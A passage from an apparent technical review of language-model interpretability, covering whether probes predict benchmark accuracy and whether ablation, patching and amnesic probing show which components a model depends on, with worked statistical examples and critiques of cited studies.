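Guessing would score 50%, so every model's hidden states contained far more information about the comparison than its answers reflected. But the probe's accuracy poorly predicts which model answers best. Llama-2 has the second-highest probe accuracy but the second-lowest answer accuracy. The correlation between the first two columns is about 0.45, but with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.45 to 0.90.

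Yuchi and colleagues found a strong correlation with model accuracy when they averaged the probes from each model's first three layers, where probe accuracy is still low. They suspect that a comparison formed only near the last layer comes too late to help with the answer. That's plausible, but with seven models of around 30 layers each, some group of layers could easily correlate with accuracy by chance.

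The answers also depended on more than numeracy. Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position, first or second, as the correct number in the solved example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama-2 switched to the other position. Its 50.8% accuracy therefore reflects this copying, which largely stopped when prompts included five examples. A correlation based on those prompts might be quite different.

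To test whether better internal comparisons lead to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra term:

loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The extra term penalises hidden states from which the probe cannot identify the larger number. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and the extra term raised it further to 94.8%, reducing the error rate by 38%. Llama-3.1 did slightly worse with the extra term, by about 10 questions out of 1,600.

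This is better evidence than the correlation, because adding the extra term improved the answers. But the term also trains the model on the correct answer a second time, which might help even if the quality of the hidden states made no difference. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never altered the hidden states directly while a model was answering.

### When size improves both

All seven models were about the same size, which removes one common source of misleading correlations. Larger models usually have higher accuracy, and probes usually do better on them too. Across a mix of small and large models, any internal measure that rises with size will correlate with accuracy, even if it is unrelated to how the models answer.

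Partial correlation is the standard way to check for this. It takes the part of each quantity that a straight line on size cannot account for and correlates what is left. Researchers usually measure size by the logarithm of the number of parameters. With r for an ordinary correlation:

partial r = (r(measure, accuracy) − r(measure, size) × r(accuracy, size)) / √((1 − r(measure, size)²) × (1 − r(accuracy, size)²))

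Suppose an internal measure has a correlation of 0.8 with model size, accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with size, and the measure and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation controlling for size is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. Size alone would produce the 0.6 correlation, and once we know a model's size, the measure adds nothing to a linear prediction of its accuracy.

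Small changes in the original correlation change the partial correlation a lot, because the denominator is only about 0.40. An original correlation of 0.7 would give a partial correlation of 0.25. An original correlation of 0.45 would give −0.38, so among models of equal size, those with higher values of the measure would tend to do worse.

An internal measure may still be relevant to accuracy even if their partial correlation, controlling for model size, is zero. Suppose accuracy depends on how clearly a model represents syntax, and larger models represent it more clearly, but a probe measures this clarity with a lot of error. Size may then predict the true clarity better than the probe does, so controlling for size could remove most of a real relationship between the probe's results and accuracy.

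Comparing models of equal size rules out size as the explanation, but the models may still differ in other ways. Qwen3 (2025) came out two years after Llama-2 (2023), and better training data could have improved both its hidden states and its answers. The best-controlled comparison uses copies of one model that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of training examples, like McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT.

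### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Comparing questions within one model rules out model size as an explanation. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* to speed up testing during training. Benchmarks that require long written answers take time to run on each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), so Liu and colleagues tried to predict the results from the hidden states for the question alone.

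The predictions were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the predictions are 0.9 and 0.4 for two questions the model gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two it gets wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs, and only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

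Liu and colleagues mainly used OLMo 3 7B, whose developers have released many of its checkpoints. For each training question, they generated eight answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained several predictors on these shares. The results below are averages over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's loss on the question | 0.580 |
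| Linear probes, averaged over layers | 0.581 |
| Small transformer that takes in the hidden states | 0.789 |

Each layer of the small transformer adds a compressed version of the large model's hidden states to its own, so the transformer can combine information across layers in ways that an average of linear predictions cannot. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 64 test questions. Checking a base-model checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47.

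A predictor trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between hidden states and correct answers hardly changes during training. But a predictor that had only learned which questions are hard, perhaps from their wording, would be just as stable, since hard questions tend to stay harder than easy ones. The study did not compare its predictor with one given only the question text, so the result doesn't show how much the hidden states contribute.

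Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared its real average score with the predicted one.

| Checkpoint | Real average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Some noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The damaged model's average accuracy fell by about 21 points, but the predicted average fell by only 6. The predictor still ranked questions by how likely the model was to get them right almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76. AUROC depends on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't fall just because they are all too high.

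The same thing can happen without deliberate damage. On Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, a predictor trained on the step-400,000 checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.74 on the final checkpoint, but its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138. A predictor trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109. Developers who want to know whether the latest checkpoint is better than the previous one need a predictor that gets the level of accuracy right as well as the ranking.

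### The right order with the wrong threshold

A model's own answers can have the same problem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 1,200 logic questions. Each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and a single change made the other half invalid. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

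A linear probe on layer 18 nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8% when tested only on types of proof that were not in its training data.

To find out where this information got lost, they looked at the scores that the model gives to the two possible answers just before it responds. The model answers YES when this margin is above zero:

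margin = score for YES − score for NO

Here are four invented cases:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a threshold of 0 | Answer with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 1.9 | YES | NO |

The margins rank the conclusions correctly, but they are all above zero, so every answer is YES. In the real data, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 types of proof and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Accuracy rose to 81.0%, with a threshold of about 2.9.

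Most of what the probe found could therefore be recovered from the model's output scores, without access to its hidden states. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

The pattern also held when Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order on five models. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Moving a threshold too far in either direction is bound to reduce accuracy, so the more informative finding is that the margin's AUROC varied much less than accuracy did.

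For predicting accuracy, the comparison between model sizes is the most useful part of the study.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe did equally well on the two larger models, yet the 8B model's written answers were 8 points less accurate. Its threshold was well placed, but 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A benchmark score depends on whether a model has the information, whether its threshold is in the right place and whether it answers in the expected format. A probe measures only whether the model has the information, so it will predict scores well only if the models hardly differ in threshold placement and in how often they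 follow the format.

This doesn't help explain the null result for syntax, though. BLiMP compares two sentences, so any constant preference cancels out and there is no threshold to set incorrectly.

Some of the probe's success had little to do with logic. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, because an invalid conclusion often sounds odd by itself. The premises mattered most for conclusions in which the researchers had swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words. For these conclusions, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

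A new threshold also can't fix every failure. When the researchers asked for the letter B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin ranked the examples almost perfectly in reverse, which no threshold can fix. In another task, the smallest model had to judge where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. It again always answered YES, but even a probe reached only 0.58. A model with 50% accuracy can therefore contain a lot of information about the correct answer or almost none.

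Finally, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves. Ten simple features of the written text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. On Qwen3-4B, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probes 0.818 under the stricter of two definitions of a correct conclusion. The features worked well because these models often failed by writing fragments. A probe's score therefore means little without a comparison to how well the visible text alone predicts correctness.

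### Forecasting behaviour on new kinds of input

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy on an existing benchmark by running the model, so internal measurements would be more valuable if they could predict accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. These inputs differ systematically from the ones used to train or study the model.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like "(()". A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. Some models accepted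 all of these strings, as a model that only counts would, while others rejected nearly all.

Li and colleagues used only a model's attention weights on the familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. Nesting fails at any position where there have been more closing parentheses than opening ones, as at the third symbol of "())(". In some models, an attention head consistently gave such positions either more or less attention than all the others. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

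Training settings could produce this link in the same way as size. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, affected which rule a model learned. On randomly chosen held-out models, predictions from the settings alone had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for predictions from the attention heads. But when the test models came from a combination of settings absent from the predictor's training data, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings and only to 0.73 for the heads. The heads evidently carried some information that the settings did not.

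Li and colleagues also studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question moves "does" to the front. A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb would move "doesn't" instead. They forecast which verb a model would move by checking whether it had a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences. Based on the reported figures, about 45 of the 59 models with such a head tended to move the correct verb, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so size and settings cannot explain the difference.

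Ablating these heads changed almost nothing in the question models. In the parenthesis models, the ablation made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one type of nesting-related head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more. The presence of the second type was correlated with following the rule, even though, according to this test, those heads made models follow it less.

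The evidence for this last result is less direct than it seems, because it comes from sorting the heads by their attention on the new strings, whereas the forecasts used attention on familiar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their attention on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the second type attended to something different on the new strings.

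### Forecasts from a known mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started from parts of the model that affect its answers. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research found that models solve this partly by representing whether the answer is the first or second name.

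Huang and colleagues looked for directions in the hidden states that carry this piece of information. They searched for directions that, when copied from one sentence into another, changed the answer in the expected way. To forecast whether the model would get a new sentence right, they copied the information from that sentence into several others that the model had already answered correctly. If the new sentence's answer was the first name, the model should now have produced the first name in each of the others too. The score is the share of cases in which it did:

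score = (number of sentences with the expected answer) / (number of sentences tried)

The paper calls this counterfactual simulation and tests it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten changes to the input, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROC for four of the changes, with the best of several ways to calculate the model's confidence from its output probabilities.

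| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Dollar sign changed to lira | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Which name comes next? Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual questions in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU with distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

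The first row shows why testing on familiar inputs is not enough. With prices in dollars, the probe had an AUROC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907, so anyone choosing a method on that basis would have picked the probe. When the currency symbol was changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, presumably because it had relied on something that correlated with correct answers only when the prices were in dollars.

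Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. But it requires a known mechanism, and its lead was small where researchers knew little about the mechanism. MMLU's questions range from law to algebra and share only their multiple-choice format. On the original MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785).

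Some hidden states in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these states properly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, if a model always identifies the two names in a prompt but sometimes confuses their order, the part that identifies names is essential, but measuring it won't help predict when the model will make a mistake.

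### Harder problems and other people's essays

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition to make such forecasts for difficult mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as different side lengths for a triangle, and have to predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly. For each problem, mathematicians wrote a program that calculates the correct answer for any new values, so the organisers can generate as many versions as they like.

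The competition plans to use 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 1,200 development cases and 240 test cases. Before the competition opened, the organisers tried two methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem predicted robustness with 58.4% accuracy, give or take 7.5 points. Guessing would score 50%, so this result could easily be luck. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69.2%, give or take 10.1 points. This is more promising, but the classifier uses signals from the whole written solution, while the probe uses only the problem.

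Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, had enough data to show how a probe can fail on new material. They predicted language learners' proficiency from their essays, rather than a model's accuracy. They used hidden states from seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and essays from nine collections in seven languages.

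They measured agreement with the official levels by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors count much more than small ones. They compared the probes with a simple model that used only the essay's length and its average word and sentence lengths.

| Test essays | Probes | Lead over the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training essays | 0.587 | 0.141 |
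| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.043 |

A probe can use differences between the collections to guess a writer's level. In the Italian collection, 96% of the writers are at the second or third level, so a probe that only detects Italian can make a good guess. In one of the English collections, all the texts answer the same question and almost none of the writers are at the two lowest levels, so the topic is also a clue. These clues don't help with a collection that the probe wasn't trained on.

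The fall from 0.587 to 0.379 somewhat exaggerates the probes' failure, because the simple model's score also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34. Levels in an unfamiliar collection are harder for any method to predict, partly because some collections contain a narrow range of levels. The probes' lead over the simple model is a fairer comparison. It shrank from about 0.14 to 0.04, which suggests that most of what the hidden states added beyond text length was specific to the collections.

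### Using a forecast without knowing its cause

Li and colleagues argue that an internal pattern can be worth measuring even if it doesn't cause the behaviour it predicts. They cite genetic studies that link red hair to a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use that link when choosing a dose, although dyeing a patient's hair would not change the dose required. Similarly, someone could use attention to badly nested parentheses to decide which models to test first, but not to work out how to repair a model that has learned to count.

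A forecast of this kind also depends on the correlation holding in the new conditions, which is hard to judge without knowing its cause. The probe's score of 0.955 on dollar prices gave no indication that it would fail on prices with a lira sign. Testing on several deliberately different kinds of input, as Huang and colleagues did, gives some protection, but only against changes like the ones tested.

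Optimising a measure may also stop it from predicting accuracy. Yuchi and colleagues trained on the probe's loss with good results, but they trained the models to give correct answers at the same time. If a developer trained only for a better probe score, the model might learn to represent the comparison in the probed layer without using it to answer.

Within these limits, a forecast can still help people decide where to look for errors. How much it helps depends on how common errors are, which can't be seen from a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model answers 1,000 questions about prices in lira with 91% accuracy, and a method flags 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the method will flag 72 of the 90 wrong answers and 182 of the 910 right ones. Only 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Someone checking the flagged answers by hand would find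 most of the errors by reading about a quarter of all the answers, but discarding the flagged answers would remove more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

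## Does disabling a component show that the score depends on it?

An attention pattern can predict what a model will do without causing it. When Li and colleagues disabled the heads that had predicted their question models' behaviour, that behaviour barely changed. Disabling a component is a more direct test than a correlation, but the result can still be misleading. Accuracy may fall because the change pushed later layers outside their normal range, or because the component supports everything the model does. If accuracy doesn't fall, other components may have compensated.

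### What to put in the component's place

Suppose that one attention head's output, simplified to a single number, is 5 for plural subjects and 3 for singular ones, and that a later component favours the plural verb when this number is above 4.

Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This removes the information, but no real sentence produces a value that low, and later layers may respond unpredictably. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over many inputs, which is 4 if half of the subjects are plural. This keeps the part of the output that never varies, but no real sentence produces a 4 either. Resample ablation uses the head's output from a different, randomly chosen input. That value is always realistic, but half the time it will be 5, so a plural sentence will keep the right information by chance.

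With activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. They run the model on "The sisters who met Cheryl" and on "The sister who met Cheryl", copy the head's output from the second run into the first, and see how far the model's preference moves from "bake" towards "bakes". If the margin is the log-probability of "bake" minus that of "bakes", a common measure is:

effect = (margin in first run − margin after patching) / (margin in first run − margin in second run)

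If the margin is 2.0 in the first run, −1.5 in the second and 0.6 after patching, then patching lowers the first run's margin by 1.4. The gap between the two runs is 3.5, so the effect is 1.4/3.5 = 0.4. Researchers can also patch a single direction within a hidden state, though this may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of small groups of units on BLiMP. In five of seven models, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the units' average activations were almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

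### Necessary, sufficient or specific

A component is necessary for a task if the model does worse without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the right behaviour when the rest of the model lacks the relevant information. If two attention heads both carry the subject's number, and the model needs only one of them to choose the right verb form, each head is sufficient but neither is necessary.

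*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) follows patching with zero ablation because patching finds heads that carry enough information to change how a model reasons, while ablation tests whether the model needs them. A model may not need a set of heads even when that set can support most of its accuracy. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 70% of its accuracy when researchers left only a set of heads with near-zero relevance active and zeroed the rest, yet removing that set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. Evidently, either other heads could do the same work or some of the heads outside the set had been interfering.

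Specificity is a separate matter. In this invented example, removing component A damages every task equally, while removing B damages only one.

| Task | Intact model | Random component removed | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 90% | 88% | 60% | 60% |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 78% | 50% | 79% |
| Factual questions | 70% | 68% | 40% | 69% |

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define two measures that distinguish these cases:

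necessity = (accuracy with random components removed − accuracy with the chosen ones removed) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = drop on a task from removing its own components − average drop on that task from removing other tasks' components

For agreement, A and B both have a necessity of (88 − 60)/90 ≈ 0.31. The specificity gap compares circuits found for different tasks. If a search returned A for all three tasks, the gap for agreement would be 30 − 30 = 0. If it returned B for agreement and components that hardly affect agreement for the other two, the gap would be close to 30. Agreement accuracy depends on A, but so does every other score, so we learn little from A about how the model handles agreement.

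Some real components resemble B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Disabling them reduced performance on GSM8K by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, but on general tasks by only 1%. Disabling five random heads reduced GSM8K performance by about 6%. Disabling the original five reduced performance on plain arithmetic even more than on GSM8K, so they are probably used for calculation in general.

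In other cases, ablating random units has most of the same effect. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* also reports that mean-ablating the 1% of units most closely linked to each area of grammar in BLiMP lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88%. Ablating random units instead lowered it by 5.82%.

### Erasing a property from the hidden states

A probe can find information that a model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes the information a probe has found and checks whether BERT can still predict words. Barez and colleagues point out that this tests the effect of losing the information, whereas patching tests whether the information is sufficient.

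Elazar and colleagues first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final hidden states. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state that lay along the classifier's direction, using the formula Li and Kim used to remove a property from their grammaticality probes. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from a hidden state of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The property may still be predictable from a different direction, so they repeated the two steps until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

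BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
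| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could tell where phrases began and ended, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Earlier layers may still have used it, since it was removed only after the last layer. Removing information about basic parts of speech, however, lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions.

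The fall from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is much less convincing than it looks, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost all the information in the representation. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, as in its training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions. By their own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

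They also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance for word prediction, but this result depends on how probe accuracy is measured. The probe for types of name is 93.5% accurate, but always guessing the most common label is already 86.1% accurate. Ranking the six properties by how far the probe beats that guess raises the rank correlation with the fall in word-prediction accuracy from about zero to 0.77. Six properties are too few to be conclusive, and properties with many labels also had more directions removed, which could produce the correlation by itself.

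*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original amnesic probing procedure on three tasks with two later methods, mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise and remove less from the model's representations. On two of the tasks, removing random directions did more damage than the original procedure did. Removing random directions did not do more damage than either newer method on any task.

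### Retrieval heads and their random rivals

Retrieval heads are attention heads that find relevant information in a long text. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, looked for them by measuring how much attention each head directed from the words of a question to its answer. They then zeroed the outputs of the top-ranked heads while the models answered questions about 32,000-token texts. For comparison, they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

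| Model and heads removed | Intact score | Without retrieval heads | Random sets, median | Random sets, range | Random sets at least as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 heads | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 52.6–85.5 | 3 of 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 heads | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 37.8–70.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 heads | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 52.8–71.2 | 0 of 23 |

The retrieval heads clearly matter more than typical heads from the same layers. But in Llama, removing any one of three random sets of heads hurt performance as much as removing the 16 chosen heads. Ma and colleagues traced this to two heads in layer 8 that their search had missed. Removing just one of these lowered the score by 17 points, so attention to the answer is a useful but incomplete guide to which heads the score depends on.

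How strong the Llama result is depends on the statistical question. Ma and colleagues compared the chosen heads with the average random set and found a clearly significant difference of 21 points. This indicates that the difference would probably hold up on other texts. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ask instead how unusual a set is among its random rivals. If b of R random sets do at least as well on the measure, then:

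p = (b + 1)/(R + 1)

On this test, the p-value is 4/24 ≈ 0.17 for the 16 Llama heads and 1/24 ≈ 0.04 for the Qwen heads. The result for 64 heads is striking, but with only ten random sets for comparison, its p-value cannot be lower than 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

Kadir and Sonntag studied models that answer questions about images. They ranked attention heads by how much they attended to the relevant part of an image, and used the rankings to build 12 sets of 100 heads. The sets differed in the kind of question, the image collection, and whether the attention came from the question's words, the last token of the prompt or the generated answer.

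To test necessity, they stopped each set of heads from attending to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B and measured the fall in the probability of the correct answer. They then subtracted the fall measured with an unrelated image, since that part could not come from losing useful evidence. The remaining fall was 0.116 and 0.126 for the two best sets and averaged about zero for random sets. Both of the best sets were based on attention from the words in requests such as "Find the truck." Sets based on attention from the last token did no better than random ones, and neither did the 100 heads that attended most to images overall.

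Only the two best sets remained significant after a correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag compared each of these two with 250 random sets but each of the other ten with only 20, so the smallest p-value those ten could reach was 1/21 ≈ 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after the correction. Two more sets based on the question's words did beat all 20 of the random sets they were compared with.

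In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag forced each set of heads to attend to a chosen picture in a grid of four and checked whether the answer followed. None of the 12 sets steered the model better than the random sets used for comparison. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, where 0 means no steering. Two earlier studies had each used only one random set, which could have made almost any set of heads look good or bad. But Kadir and Sonntag's intervention was very strong, and a pilot with weaker steering suggested that some of the chosen sets do steer better than random ones under those conditions.

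### When other heads take over

Suppose that one head adds 2 units to the log-probability of the right verb, and a later head adds 1.5 only when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the log-probability by 0.5, not 2.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, observed something similar when models copied a sentence hidden in a long document. They counted a head as a retrieval head at a given step if it attended most to a token in the hidden sentence and the model generated that same token. Llama-3.1-8B had about 13 such heads per step, but 238 of its 1,024 heads qualified at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) averaged 0.28, which for two sets of 13 would mean about six shared heads.

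Researchers let the model choose a token, identified the retrieval heads for that step, disabled them and made the model choose again. When they disabled five or more heads, between 4.5 and 7 of the 20 heads that do the most retrieval on average became retrieval heads for that step. These backups didn't preserve accuracy, which fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled. Disabling heads chosen afresh at each step did far more harm than disabling the usual top heads.

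This comparison favours the fresh choices, because Lin and colleagues selected them using the token the model was about to copy. Some of the apparent turnover may also come from the strict definition, since a head that splits its attention almost evenly between two tokens can gain or lose its status through a tiny change. The experiment still shows that a fixed list can underestimate how much a model relies on retrieval, because it omits heads that matter only at certain steps.

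### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Many researchers credited this ability to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Martha Jones" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Martha", an induction head attends to "Jones". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent the task, such as naming a country's capital.

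Induction heads were identified from their attention weights on repeated random tokens. Function-vector heads were identified by patching, which involved shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples, replacing one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for the same task, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

They then replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. The two groups had few or no heads in common, though heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other.

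Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, this time without removing any head that ranked in the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it seriously. Much of the importance of induction heads had apparently come from those that also behaved like function-vector heads.

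The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, even though Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to find and test the heads. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers in this kind of task, but chose induction heads for their attention pattern on random text.

A claim that a head drives in-context learning can also be right or wrong depending on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier work measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed that score more than removing function-vector heads did.

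### Do circuits belong to their tasks?

Li and Subramani applied their two measures to circuits for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of patching every attention head and feed-forward block, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They built circuits from individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward blocks, in the same way. The results below come from one of their two estimation methods.

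| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 29.4 |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to a task, but the circuit for a single example shared few neurons with the circuit for its task. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from these features behaved much like neuron circuits.

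The circuits lack specificity partly because their components are large. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components, and over 90% of those in its circuits were feed-forward blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two circuits that each contain most of these blocks must overlap heavily, and removing either circuit would severely hurt the model's performance on almost any task. Addition was an exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

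Circuits differed more between estimation methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the first method's circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. High necessity therefore doesn't show that a method has found *the* circuit for a task.

### Intervening during training

All of these experiments alter a finished model. A component may lose its purpose during training but become so entangled with others that removing it still damages the model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare such components to the human tailbone. To avoid this problem, they intervened while BERT was being trained.

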